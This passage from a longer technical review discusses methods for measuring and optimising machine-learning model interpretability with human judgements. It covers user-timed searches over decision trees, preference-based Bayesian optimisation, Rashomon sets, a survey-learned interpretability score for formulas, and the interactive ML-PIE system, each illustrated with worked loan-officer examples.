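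Real trees do not lie on a line, so Lage and colleagues measure the distance between trees' feature importances, which are lists of how much each feature contributes to a tree's predictions. This measure ignores a tree's shape, so a shallow tree and a deep one count as practically identical if they rely on the same features in the same proportions. The researchers suggest better similarity measures as future work, especially for comparing different types of model.

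Their Gaussian process also treats each group's average time as almost exact. They add only $10^{-7}$ to the calculation, to avoid numerical problems, but an average over seven or nine people can easily be off by a second or more. If the lender allowed for an error of about 2 seconds in each average, the prediction for position 3 would rise from 8.9 to 9.6 seconds. Without that allowance, one distracted officer can cause the search to move away from a good group of trees.

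### Local trees for neural networks

Nobody can work out a neural network's output by reading its weights. For these models, Lage and colleagues give people a small decision tree that imitates the network around a single input. To build it for one input, they

1. find the 20 most similar examples in the data and use their spread to generate 10,000 artificial points nearby;
2. run the network on every point and note whether its output matches the output for the original input;
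3. fit decision trees of increasing depth, up to ten questions, until one agrees with the network on at least 90% of the points set aside for checking.

If nearly all the artificial points get the same output, there is nothing for a tree to explain. The input is then far from the decision boundary, the border at which the network's output changes, and gets the full score of max-RT without anyone reading anything. The network's score is

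$$p(M) \propto (\text{share near boundary}) \times (\text{mean HIS there}) + (\text{share far away}) \times \text{max-RT}.$$

This saves a lot of questions, but it can favour a network whose explanations are hard to read. With a cap of 60 seconds, suppose network A has 30% of its inputs near the boundary and people need 20 seconds for its local trees. It scores $0.3 \times 40 + 0.7 \times 60 = 54$. Network B has only 10% of its inputs near the boundary, but people need 45 seconds for its local trees. It scores higher, at $0.1 \times 15 + 0.9 \times 60 = 55.5$. A lender whose officers mostly look at borderline applicants would probably prefer A.

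The local tree is also only an approximation of the network. It can be used with just 90% agreement, so someone who simulates the tree perfectly can still be wrong about the network. The method for generating nearby points could also matter, but the choice of best network was mostly stable when Lage and colleagues varied the sampling settings.

### Simulated searches

Before involving people, Lage and colleagues tested the search with four proxies in place of response times: the average path length from the top question to a verdict, the average number of distinct features on that path, the total number of nodes, and the total number of features used. They ran these tests on the census and mushroom datasets, an artificial dataset, and a large forest cover dataset for which they trained 250 neural networks.

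They first asked how much it matters if the wrong proxy is optimised. They treated one proxy as the truth, took the best model by that proxy, and looked up its rank by another. Sometimes the model ranked far down the list. The proxies also disagreed in a very different pattern on the artificial dataset than on the real ones, which is a reason not to choose a proxy by trying it out on artificial data.

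Next they calculated the right proxy on only a few inputs, to imitate a quiz that people could finish. This often found a better model than calculating the wrong proxy on 1,000 inputs, though the neural networks needed more inputs than the trees. The result is the main argument for short user studies, because it shows that a rough measurement of the right thing can be more useful than an exact measurement of the wrong one. But the simulated measurements were rough only because they used few inputs, while real answers also vary with the reader's skill, mood and attention.

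Finally, they ran the ten-step search 100 times with each proxy and compared it with 1,000 random draws of ten models. The search did better with all four proxies on the three datasets they report. Random choice is a strong baseline, because the best of ten random picks from 500 trees ranks about 45th on average, which is in the top tenth. A lender who can't set up a Gaussian process would still get a reasonable tree by testing ten random ones, provided the studies are precise enough to identify the best one.

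### Two searches with people

Lage and colleagues then ran the ten-round search with machine-learning researchers, seven on the census data and nine on the mushroom data. After the ten quizzes of eight questions each, participants took two more for comparison, on trees that were the best by a proxy. Each participant answered about 96 questions in all.

Average response times fell over the ten rounds in both runs. The search arrived at a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths on the mushroom data, and one with the fewest features on the census data. The algorithm had no access to these counts, so they could affect the search only through people's response times. Lage and colleagues conclude that different notions of interpretability may matter for different datasets.

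The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The differences between trees were not statistically significant, and each dataset had only one search. A second group starting from another tree might have ended up with the fewest features on the mushroom data too. The human runs also had no comparison with randomly chosen trees, so the evidence for the Gaussian process comes only from the simulations.

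Another limit is that the search only matched the best proxy trees on response time. A much simpler procedure, testing the best tree by each of the four proxies, would have taken four user studies instead of ten and done about as well here. The search is worth the extra studies when people's speed depends on something that none of the proxies captures, but neither of these two runs was such a case.

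The experiments with people covered only decision-tree models, so the use of local trees for neural networks is supported only by simulations. The search also selects only from models that are already trained, and an officer's slow answer doesn't change the questions in any tree. If none of the 500 trees checks missed payments in the order officers find natural, more user studies won't produce one that does.

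### Asking for preferences instead of times

Later work on Bayesian optimisation makes the individual question cheaper. Instead of timing an officer on eight applicants per tree, the lender can show her two trees and ask which is easier to use. The preference becomes evidence about a hidden utility $f$, which the Gaussian process estimates in place of the response time. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the usual model:

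$$P(M_1 \text{ preferred to } M_2) = \Phi\left(\frac{f(M_1) - f(M_2)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the amount of noise in people's judgements. If the first tree is better by $\sigma$, people prefer it 76% of the time. The calculations become slow with many answers or many features per option, which rules the method out for fine-tuning a language model. A few hundred answers about trees should be manageable.

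A preference gives the lender less information than a time, but *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) proves that the numbers needed to find a nearly optimal option are of the same order. Its algorithm works in rounds. In each round, it repeatedly asks about the pair whose outcome is most uncertain, then drops every option that has less than a 50% chance of beating some remaining option, even on an optimistic estimate. Such an option is very unlikely to be the best. With a budget of 100 questions, the algorithm first drops options after 10 questions, and next after another 32.

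They measure performance by regret, the amount by which the options shown fall short of the best one. If people would prefer the best tree to the two trees shown with probabilities of 80% and 60%, the regret for that question is $(0.8 + 0.6 - 1)/2 = 0.2$. Over $T$ questions, they show that total regret grows no faster than about

$$\sqrt{\Gamma(T)\, T},$$

where $\Gamma(T)$ measures how much there is to learn about $f$ under the chosen similarity measure. For smooth functions $\Gamma(T)$ grows very slowly, so the average regret per question shrinks towards zero.

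Earlier bounds also contained a factor that could exceed 22,000 squared, because comparing a very good option with a very bad one gives almost no information. Dropping the bad options early avoids these comparisons.

"Of the same order" still allows a constant factor, and with a budget of 50 questions, a factor of three decides whether the lender can run the study. The proof also assumes that $f$ never changes, but officers may come to like a kind of tree after using it for an hour. Kayal and colleagues tested the algorithm on artificial functions and on existing ratings of 275 restaurants, where it had lower regret than an earlier method. These tests involved no live users and no judgments of a model's interpretability.

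How a question appears on screen also affects the answers. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026, written in 2022) had 360 people judge text summaries and image colours through six different interfaces. When people rate one item at a time, their ratings can drift as they adjust their idea of what a "4" means. Choosing between two items avoids the scale but takes more questions, and the choices can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Ou and colleagues recommend letting people rank several items at once, show how far apart the items are, and answer "I don't know".

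Ranking four trees gives the same information as six pairwise choices. But officers would have to read each decision tree, whereas they can compare four versions of a photograph at a glance. Most people can probably judge at most two or three trees carefully at a time, which the lender could check in a short pilot.

### Listing every accurate tree

A search over 500 randomly trained trees can miss the best tree because it was never trained. More recent algorithms list candidates systematically, aiming for the Rashomon set, which contains every model of a given type that performs almost as well as the best model of that type. The statistician Leo Breiman first described the underlying phenomenon, that many different models often fit the same data about equally well.

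*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of $8.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible trees four questions deep with only 20 yes-or-no features. The paper's algorithm, PRAXIS, avoids searching most of them. It tries each possible first question and completes the rest of the tree with a fast approximate method. If the resulting tree is too poor, it discards the question and everything below it. Otherwise it repeats the process on each branch with the remaining error allowance.

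On a credit dataset with 30,000 rows and 225 yes-or-no features, PRAXIS took 26 seconds, while SORTeD, an exact method from *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025), took about 18 hours. Where Heile and colleagues could compare its results with the complete set, PRAXIS found at least 98% of the trees on average.

They define "almost as well" through a score that already contains a proxy:

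$$\text{score} = \text{errors} + \gamma \times \text{number of leaves}.$$

A tree belongs to the set if its score is within, say, 3% of the lowest. In one of the main settings, the penalty per leaf, $\gamma$, is 2% of the number of examples, so with 1,000 applicants each extra leaf has to prevent 20 errors to keep the score from rising. Suppose the best tree has 4 leaves and makes 120 errors, for a score of 120 + 4 × 20 = 200. The set then includes trees scoring up to 206, which allows a five-leaf tree up to 106 errors and a ten-leaf tree up to 6.

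This set probably contains none of the larger, less accurate trees that the specialist in rheumatic diseases preferred. A researcher who suspects that readers want larger trees should lower $\gamma$ before listing any, though this will also make the set bigger.

Heile and colleagues note that once the list exists, a simple loop can find the best tree by any further criterion. This works if a computer can calculate the criterion, such as fairness between groups or the use of a particular feature. Finding the best tree by reading time would require a user study for every tree, and on some datasets the list has more than a million trees. The Gaussian-process search can still help by taking the full list as its candidate set and choosing ten trees for people to study.

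SORTeD lists trees in order of score, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that users can therefore stop once they have enough good candidates. Stopping early is risky for interpretability because the first thousand trees may be near-copies of each other. A varied sample from the whole list would give readers more distinct alternatives.

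*CASHomon Sets* (2026) notes that efficient methods of this kind exist for only a few types of model. It proposes a search, similar to Bayesian optimisation, for near-optimal models across several types at once. This would let the lender put trees and formulas in one candidate set. A Gaussian process would then need a measure of how similar a tree is to a formula, a problem Lage and colleagues left open.

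### Letting one user choose

A single expert can pick the model that suits her from a varied set of accurate ones. *VAR* (2025) mentions two tools for this. TimberTrek arranges a Rashomon set of decision trees in a circular diagram that users can explore, and GamChanger lets them work interactively with additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. Browsing takes only the expert's time, but it doesn't measure how well she performs with the model she prefers.

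Such a choice can mean little when the candidates are poor, as an early medical example shows. *Segmentation, Classification and Interpretation of Breast Cancer Medical Images* (Vázquez-Lema, Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues, 2024) compares three neural networks that each identified the subtype of a breast cancer from tissue images with 38% accuracy. For each network, the researchers used LIME, the method on which Lage and colleagues based their local trees, to highlight the parts of an image that seemed to matter most. One pathologist graded the highlights from 0, for areas outside the tissue, to 5, for a perfect fit with relevant areas such as the carcinoma. In one example, he gave one network a 3 and the other two a 1. The researchers kept the network with the best grades and repeated the process with similar settings.

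Nearly half of the images in the dataset belonged to one subtype, so a program that always named that subtype might have been more accurate than any of the three networks. An accuracy threshold has to exclude such models before an expert sees them. The grades measured whether the highlights looked plausible to a pathologist, but not whether they were faithful, meaning that they reflected what had determined the network's output.

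In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) automated the choice of model for individual users. They trained additive models of bike rental demand in 92 configurations, which were similarly accurate but differed in their features, the detail of their curves and the number of interactions between features. People with management experience rated how helpful several models were for drawing business insights. After each rating, the algorithm updated its estimate of which settings that person liked and picked another model, balancing settings the person would probably like against untested ones. A control group of 55 people also rated models but received a random one for the final task.

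The 53 people in the personalised group ended up with 44 different models, which Rosenberger and colleagues take as evidence that users have distinct needs. That number is weak evidence, because giving each person one of the 92 models at random would produce about 40 different ones. Their better evidence is that individual users rated models with the same setting more consistently than if they had tossed a coin.

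However, personalisation made no measurable difference to the work. Insights from the personalised group scored 1.82 out of 6 on average, against 1.88 in the control group, and the groups found their models about equally useful and easy to use. The models had at most five features, so they may all have been easy enough for experienced managers. The choice of model might matter more with a harder task.

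## Learning an interpretability score from one survey and training against it

A learned interpretability score needs a single survey about many small models, while Lage and colleagues' search needs new user studies for every dataset. Researchers fit a function that predicts the survey answers from a model's structure, and a training algorithm can use it to score every candidate model it creates. Marco Virgolin and three colleagues did this for mathematical formulas in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*.

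### A survey about random formulas

Virgolin and colleagues generated 1,000 random formulas from up to four variables, a few constants, the four arithmetic operations, powers, square roots, sines and cosines. They left out formulas whose output was constant or became extremely large. They then prepared 1,000 questions on each of two skills.

Simulation questions asked for a formula's output. One example was

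$$\frac{5x_1 + 1}{\cos(x_2 - 3.14)} \quad \text{with } x_1 = 8,\; x_2 = 6.28,$$

and people chose the closest of −410, −41, 410 and −20.5. The top is 41 and the cosine is almost exactly −1, so the answer is −41. If the formula had only one variable, the question could instead ask people to pick its graph out of four.

Behaviour questions tested decomposability, which is whether a reader can make sense of a model part by part. They asked whether the output stays within bounds, always exists, or can be zero or negative when one variable moves through an interval and the others stay fixed. For $5\sqrt{\sin(x - 3.14)}$ with $x$ between −1 and 1, the output is bounded but does not always exist, because the sine is negative over half the interval and has no real square root there.

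Each respondent answered four questions of each kind and rated their confidence in every answer from 1 to 4. Virgolin and colleagues emailed research groups and departments at their institutions and posted the survey on Twitter and a Reddit forum for casual mathematics. In about 35 days, 334 people gave 2,672 answers.

### From 2,672 answers to 73 data points

To fit a score, the researchers replaced each formula with four counts:

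- its size $\ell$, meaning the number of variables, constants and operations;
- the number of operations, $n_\text{o}$;
- the number of non-arithmetic operations, $n_\text{nao}$, such as sines;
- the number of consecutive compositions of non-arithmetic operations, $n_\text{naoc}$, which rises when functions sit inside one another, as in the sine of a square root.

They pooled all answers about formulas with the same four counts and gave each pool the label

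$$\text{label} = \text{share of correct answers} \times \text{mean confidence},$$

with confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If people get 8 out of 10 questions right and their mean confidence is two thirds, the label is $0.8 \times 0.67 \approx 53\%$. After dropping pools with fewer than ten answers, they had 73 data points.

Pooling makes a small survey usable, but it loses differences between formulas, question types and respondents. The formulas $x_1 x_2 + x_3$ and $x_1 - x_2/7$ have the same counts, so they share a pool. Each pool also mixes simulation questions with behaviour questions. It mixes experts with beginners too, because Virgolin and colleagues thought they had too few respondents to separate them by expertise. The share of correct answers in a pool of ten has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points.

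The confidence term also has side effects. A group that answers everything correctly but always reports the lowest confidence gets a label of 0. And because the label is average accuracy times average confidence, it doesn't distinguish justified confidence from misplaced confidence. Suppose half the answers are correct, and people report full confidence in half of their answers and none in the rest. The label is 25% whether they were confident in the correct answers or the wrong ones.

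### The fitted score

Virgolin and colleagues fitted a linear model with an elastic net, a method that combines the L1 penalty with a penalty on squared weights. As a percentage, the learned score is

$$79.1 - 0.2\,\ell - 0.5\,n_\text{o} - 3.4\,n_\text{nao} - 4.5\,n_\text{naoc}.$$

Adding another variable to a formula with a plus sign increases the size by two and the operations by one, which lowers the score by 0.9 points. Wrapping one more sine around a chain of nested functions lowers it by $0.2 + 0.5 + 3.4 + 4.5 = 8.6$ points, about as much as adding nine or ten variables. The lender's formula, income divided by debt minus twice the missed payments, has seven parts and three arithmetic operations, so it scores 76.2.

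The learned score and a simple size count can rank formulas in opposite orders:

| | $x_1 x_2 + x_3$ | $\sin(\log(x_1))$ |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 5 | 3 |
| Operations | 2 | 2 |
| Non-arithmetic operations | 0 | 2 |
| Consecutive compositions | 0 | 1 |
| Learned score | 77.1 | 66.2 |

An algorithm that minimises size would pick the sine of a logarithm, while one that maximises the learned score would pick the product and sum, which most people would surely find easier to work out by hand.

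The table counts one composition because one function contains another. The definition could instead refer to the length of the chain of functions, which is two here and would lower the score to 61.7. The two formulas would still rank in the same order, but a formula with a single sine would lose 4.1 points if only nesting counts and 8.6 if a lone function is a chain of one. The published results suggest that chain length is the intended meaning. On one synthetic dataset, the median formula has six parts and loses 10.5 points. That loss fits a formula with one function and two arithmetic operations only if the lone function counts as a chain. Anyone reusing the score should confirm this in the released code.

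Virgolin and colleagues tested the score with leave-one-out cross-validation, fitting the model to 72 of the 73 data points, predicting the remaining one, and repeating this for every point. The $R^2$ on held-out points was 0.545, so about half of the variation between pools is unexplained. The mean absolute error was 26%. If that figure is in percentage points, the 11-point gap in the table is well below the score's average error.

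The score is probably even less accurate for any particular reader and formula, because the $R^2$ was calculated on averages, which hide differences between people and between formulas with the same counts. The four counts also ignore how many *different* variables a formula uses and whether its constants are awkward. A loan officer would find "income divided by debt" familiar, but it scores the same as any other quotient.

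### Searching for accuracy and interpretability together

Virgolin and colleagues used the score in genetic programming, which starts with random formulas. In each generation, the algorithm picks promising formulas as parents, swaps parts between them and changes some symbols at random. One parent might be "income − 2 × missed payments" and the other "income / debt". Replacing "income" in one parent with the whole of the other gives the lender's formula.

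The algorithm then has to decide which formulas survive. With two objectives, there is often no single best one. Suppose the lender has four candidates:

| Formula | Error | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 60 |
| B | 12 | 75 |
| C | 14 | 72 |
| D | 25 | 78 |

B has a lower error and a higher score than C, so nobody has a reason to choose C. One formula dominates another, as B does C, if it is better on at least one objective and no worse on the other. Nothing dominates A, B or D, so they form the front, the set of best available trade-offs. Virgolin and colleagues used a version of genetic programming called NSGA-II, which gives priority to formulas that few others dominate. Among formulas that tie, it gives priority to those far from their neighbours on the front, which keeps the population varied.

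With a penalty weighted by $\lambda$, the lender must decide before training how much weight to give interpretability, and each run produces one model. A search with two objectives returns the whole front. The lender can then see that moving from A to B raises interpretability by 15 points and error by 2, while moving from B to D raises interpretability by 3 more points and error by another 13.

In each run, Virgolin and colleagues kept a population of 1,000 formulas for 100 generations, far too many formulas for people to judge one by one.

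### What the learned score changed

The researchers compared the learned score with formula size as the second objective, using the same algorithm. They ran each version 50 times on each of 13 datasets, five synthetic and eight real. To compare the fronts, they sorted each one by error and looked at formulas in the same relative position. Near the accurate end, at the 5th percentile, formulas from the learned-score search had significantly lower errors on new data in 9 datasets. At the 25th percentile, this was true in 7. (The text counts both out of 12 datasets, although the results cover 13.)

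These comparisons match formulas by their position on the front, but formulas in the same position can differ in how hard they are to read. On the airfoil dataset, formulas at the 5th percentile had a median test error of 0.519 and 13 parts with the learned score, against 0.586 and 5 parts with size. In the middle of its front, the learned-score search also had a median error of 0.586 with 5 parts, so the two searches seem to have found much the same compromise there. The learned-score search also kept some longer, more accurate formulas that the size search had discarded.

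Virgolin and colleagues offer a similar explanation. Because the learned score depends on four counts, fewer formulas dominate one another, so more survive and the search is less likely to settle too early on one kind of formula. They had not designed the score to do this. A score with four arbitrary weights might have the same benefit. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the improvement in accuracy came from the survey answers.

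No participants judged the formulas that the search produced. The researchers inspected examples from three datasets themselves and called the ones found with the learned score "arguably" more interpretable. These formulas were often slightly longer but used fewer non-arithmetic functions, which the score rewards. Showing the survey's respondents pairs of finished formulas, one from each search, would have tested the claim more directly.

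In *A Comparison of Structural Complexity Metrics for Explainable Genetic Programming*, Brotto Rebuli, Giacobini and colleagues (2023) tried the score on six datasets alongside simpler measures such as depth, size and number of distinct features. They also used its four counts as separate objectives instead of adding them up. They judged the most accurate formula from each method on its structure, its error and the features it used. On four of the six datasets, they rated the formula from the separate counts as the best or joint best. They never chose the formula from the combined score. The formula from a plain count of operations, which needs no survey, was best or joint best on three.

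On the dataset for heating buildings, the formula from the combined score used no input features, so it gave every building the same prediction. This happened because a single constant scores 78.9, the highest possible value, and a search with two objectives will always keep such a formula unless an accuracy threshold excludes it. Brotto Rebuli and colleagues can't tell whether the separate counts did better because they preserved more trade-offs or because the weights in the combined score need improving. They also judged interpretability themselves, without participants.

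### Formulas that the survey did not cover

The survey's formulas were randomly generated, but the search produces formulas that fit data. Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues point out in *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models* that feedback collected before a search may not cover the kinds of formula the search finds. Virgolin and colleagues' search could use logarithms and exponentials, which the survey did not include. The score of 66.2 for $\sin(\log(x_1))$ therefore assumes that logarithms are as hard as the average non-arithmetic function in the survey. The search also allowed formulas with up to 100 parts, far more than those in the survey had.

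The gap matters more when a model is trained against the score than when the score only describes finished models, because optimisation tends to find formulas that the score rates too highly. Virgolin's later system, ML-PIE, narrows the gap by asking the user during the search about formulas it has found. A lender who prefers a single survey could run the search once with a rough score, survey officers about a sample of the formulas it finds, and fit the final score to those answers.

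### Using a score that has no gradient

Genetic programming only has to compare scores, so it doesn't matter if they jump from one value to another. Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which calculates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves all the weights in the direction that reduces it. A count doesn't provide that direction, because small changes to the weights often don't affect it. If the lender measures a network by the length of a decision tree that imitates it, a tiny change to one weight usually leaves the tree unchanged, and a slightly larger change may add a whole branch.

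Tree regularisation, which Mike Wu and colleagues introduced in 2018, gets around this problem. The aim is to minimise

$$\text{error}(W) + \lambda\,\Omega(W),$$

where $W$ stands for all the network's weights and $\Omega(W)$ is the average number of questions an input has to pass through in a tree that mimics the network. Since $\Omega$ has no useful gradient, a second, small network learns to predict it:

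1. During training, save the main network's weights at many different moments.
2. For each saved set of weights, fit a decision tree to the network's outputs and measure its average path length.
3. Train the small network to predict the path length from the weights.
4. Continue training the main network with the small network's prediction as the penalty.
5. Repeat the process from time to time, because the predictions become unreliable as the weights move away from the saved ones.

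The small network's output changes smoothly with the weights, so it has a gradient. For example, a network with a single weight $w$ might have imitating trees with an average path of 3 questions at $w = 1$ and 5 at $w = 2$. A straight line through these points predicts $1 + 2w$, which has a slope of 2. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty adds 0.2 to the gradient, so training will lower $w$ unless doing so would increase the error faster than it reduces the penalty.

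These five steps don't involve asking people anything. Path length is a proxy for interpretability, and the specialist in Lavrac's account preferred longer trees. To bring in human judgement, the lender could time officers as they read 100 imitating trees, then fit a score that predicts reading time from each tree's number of questions, depth and number of distinct features. This score would replace path length in step 2, and the other steps would stay the same.

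Officers would only have to read trees, which they can do, not lists of weights. The lender could also retrain the small network without calling them back, because a computer can apply the fitted score to any new tree. Training the small network directly on officers' times would require a user study for every saved set of weights.

This approach adds a layer of approximation. The fitted score only approximates the officers' reading times, and the small network only approximates the fitted score. If the score explains half of the variation in reading times, even a perfect small network can't recover the other half. The tree also only approximates the main network, like the local trees that Lage and colleagues fitted.

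### Interpretability losses in a language model

Researchers can do without the small predictor if they write the penalty as a smooth function from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this when they trained Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters from the developer Guide Labs. Its training objective has the general form

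$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_\text{task} + \sum_j \lambda_j\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{interp},j}.$$

The task loss measures how well the model fills in hidden words in a text. The interpretability losses tie parts of its computation to concepts, which are topics or styles a person could recognise, such as Mediterranean cuisine or sarcasm.

Just before it chooses a word, the model splits its internal state into a weighted sum of named concepts, a weighted sum of unnamed ones and a remainder. The last step is linear, so the contributions of the three parts add up exactly to the model's score for each possible word. This alone doesn't make the names accurate. The variable called "sports" might also carry information about gender, or the remainder might account for most of the score. The losses are meant to discourage both problems.

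The concept loss compares the model's concept values with labels on short passages of text. A label marks that a concept occurs somewhere in the passage, without marking the word. If $k_{c,t}$ is the model's estimated probability of concept $c$ at word $t$, the probability that it occurs at least once among the passage's hidden words is

$$k_c = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t}).$$

With probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 at three hidden words, this gives $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.712$. If the passage has the label, the loss for that concept is $-\log 0.712 \approx 0.34$; otherwise it is $-\log 0.288 \approx 1.24$. A small change in any of the three probabilities causes a small change in the loss, so gradient descent can use it directly.

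Madsen and colleagues report that the named concepts reduced performance by a small amount, which stayed the same as they increased the computing power used for training by a factor of about 1,000. On average, Steerling-8B came within roughly 10% of the benchmark results of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Their interpretability measures, which include how accurately the model predicts the concept labels and how much of its output passes through concepts, improved with scale. But a computer calculates these measures, and they don't show whether people understand the larger models better.

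The labels also come from language models. Mistral Small described 44 million passages with about 500 million short tags, such as "fishing-techniques". The team grouped the roughly 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters, removed about 17,000 that Mistral Small rated as incoherent, and used it to name the rest. Merging near-duplicates left a library of 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then labelled the 1.5 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. People rated how well tags and concepts fitted samples of 50 passages, but the team used these ratings to check the library, not as training labels.

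The main human evidence is a two-phase study. In the first phase, nine annotators saw lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept. They made up a name for each list and rated whether it formed a recognisable concept. The study covered 100 concepts, usually with three annotators each. Annotators rated the list a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, borderline in 27% and noise in 17%.

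In the second phase, eight annotators rated possible names for 34 concepts without knowing where the names came from. On a scale from 1 to 5, the language model's names averaged 3.98 and names written by other annotators averaged 3.50. Names of similar but wrong concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers picked them.

This is reasonable evidence that a language model can name a list of related words about as well as a person can. But the study covers 0.1% of the library, and its annotators judged words from labelled text, not Steerling-8B's own variables. Madsen and colleagues use a language model to judge whether those variables match their names. The study also doesn't test whether a loan officer who sees the concepts could predict the model's output or notice its mistakes.

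The team could bring human judgement into the loss by giving more weight to concepts that people recognise easily. With three annotators per concept, rating the whole library would take about 101,000 answers. The team could instead collect ratings for 1,000 random concepts and fit a score to predict the rest. This would take about 3,000 answers, only slightly more than Virgolin and colleagues collected from 334 volunteers.

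## Asking users short questions while the model trains

During training, users can judge the models an algorithm is currently producing, and the algorithm can use each answer to choose what to produce next. In ML-PIE, a user picks the more interpretable of two formulas while genetic programming evolves new ones. In a method for medical records, the user accepts or rejects a single link between a code and a concept, such as the sedative lorazepam and "anxiety". Both kinds of question take seconds to answer, and both methods have to learn from only a few dozen or a hundred answers.

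### Picking one of two formulas

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021), in *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation*, built ML-PIE around one question: which of these two formulas do you find more interpretable? Their screenshot pairs

$$x_0^3 - \ln\left(\left|\max\left(x_{16},\, \tfrac{x_4}{x_{18}x_9} + x_{13}\right)\right|\right)x_6 + x_{12} - x_4 \quad\text{with}\quad \left(\ln(|x_{12}|) + x_4\right)x_4.$$

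The user sees two formulas and clicks on one, and then another pair appears. She doesn't have to define interpretability, calculate an output or give a rating. Meanwhile, the search continues without waiting for her. It looks for formulas with a low error and a high interpretability score, which is computed by a small neural network that learns from her clicks.

The network receives six counts for each formula. Four are close to those in the 2020 survey score, and the other two are the number of constants and the number of different variables. Before the first question, the network trains briefly on the survey score's ratings of 100 random formulas, so that it can give the search sensible ratings if the user is slow to respond.

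Let $\hat\psi_1$ and $\hat\psi_2$ be the network's scores for the two formulas on screen. The loss after a click is

$$\mathcal{L} = l\,(\hat\psi_1 - \hat\psi_2),$$

where $l$ is $-1$ if the user prefers the first formula and $+1$ if she prefers the second. Suppose the scores are 0.2 and 0.5 and she prefers the first. The loss is

$$-1 \times (0.2 - 0.5) = 0.3.$$

Raising the first score by 0.1 or lowering the second by 0.1 would lower the loss by 0.1, so gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to do both. If a few steps bring the scores to 0.4 and 0.3, the loss is $-0.1$ and the scores agree with the user's answer.

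This loss specifies only which of two scores should be higher, which is all genetic programming needs. But it pushes the scores apart just as hard when the network already ranks them correctly, until they approach the limits of $-1$ and $1$. The preference model from Bayesian optimisation, by contrast, barely changes after an answer it had predicted with near certainty.

Each answer carries over to every formula with similar counts, so a hundred clicks can guide a search through thousands of formulas. But the network gives the same score to formulas with the same counts, so it can't learn that a loan officer prefers "income divided by debt", which she uses every day, to "income divided by postcode".

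### Comparisons as a training signal

Virgolin and colleagues first tested the design without people, using the survey score in place of a user. A network that learned from comparisons reproduced the score's ranking of 1,000 random formulas faster than a network that learned from numerical ratings. But the researchers gave the comparison network twice as many answers, because they judged that a rating takes more effort than the click needed for a comparison. The result therefore favours comparisons only if people can make about two of them in the time they need for one rating.

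Asking users to compare groups can be more efficient than asking them to compare pairs. In a user study for *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), experts gave feedback for 21 minutes with each of two tools, one showing pairs of behaviours and the other letting them compare groups. They found the pair tool easier to use, but all except one gave more preferences with the group tool. The policies (rules for choosing actions) trained on the group tool's preferences received 61% more reward on average, and the group tool produced the better policy in seven of ten sessions. The advantage may be smaller for ML-PIE, because a formula takes longer to read than a movement takes to watch.

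### Choosing what to show next

To find its least reliable scores, ML-PIE uses dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. Developers normally use dropout only during training, but ML-PIE keeps it on when scoring formulas. It scores each formula ten times with a quarter of the units off. The mean is the formula's score and the standard deviation is its uncertainty. If five of the ten predictions are 0.1 and five are 0.5, the score is 0.3 and the uncertainty is about 0.2. If all ten are 0.3, the score is the same but the uncertainty is zero.

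The user sees the formulas with the highest uncertainty so far. In the simulated tests, this made the network learn faster. The network can also replace the Gaussian process in the search among trained trees. It takes less compute, and its training time grows more slowly with the number of answers.

However, ML-PIE measures uncertainty for each formula separately. Even when the network is uncertain about two formulas, the user's choice between them can be easy to predict, for example if one has 25 parts and the other has three. The network then learns little from her click. The algorithm of Kayal and colleagues avoids this by picking the *pair* whose outcome is hardest to predict. Dropout also misses errors when all ten predictions agree on a wrong score, so the user may never see the formulas whose scores she would most want to correct.

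### Why ask about formulas the search has found

The random formulas in the 2020 survey differed from those that a search finds. Virgolin and colleagues point out that such a mismatch also wastes some of the user's effort. For example, they publish nine formulas that ML-PIE found for a credit dataset, and none contains a logarithm, a cube or any other non-arithmetic function. A loan officer who had spent half an hour answering questions about nested sines would not have improved the score for this problem.

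Asking users questions during the search can also correct errors in the score that the search exploits. For example, if the network rates long sums too highly, they will spread through the population. If the network's predictions for them are uncertain, the user will soon see one and reject it.

The user has to be present while the model trains and has to keep up with it. Early generations pass quickly because their formulas are small, so users answer fewer questions in each of them. The score therefore contains the least information about the user during the stage that determines which broad kinds of formula are kept. Virgolin and colleagues suggest pausing the search at times. They also note that the network can start from one trained for other users, so the lender could start a new officer with her colleagues' score.

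### Sixty-one students at the controls

Sixty-one engineering students from Trieste and Chalmers universities tried the system on a dataset of Boston house values and on the credit dataset, where the task is to predict approval. They completed 49 runs on housing and 45 on credit. Each run took about ten minutes, and the search kept 256 formulas of up to 25 parts in each of 50 generations.

About half of the runs collected 100 answers or more, or an average of at least one click every six seconds. In the pilot by Lage and colleagues, people took about 31 seconds to work out a single output of a decision tree, so the students were probably relying on first impressions. They also didn't know what the variables meant, because the formulas showed only $x_0$, $x_1$ and so on. The screen showed each formula's size below it, which may have encouraged them to pick the shorter one.

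The network's ranking rarely disagreed with the next click, and its uncertainty fell quickly. The formulas also became simpler towards the interpretable end of each front. Some still looked odd, such as

$$\frac{x_{12}}{x_{12}}\,(x_{12} + x_{12} - x_5),$$

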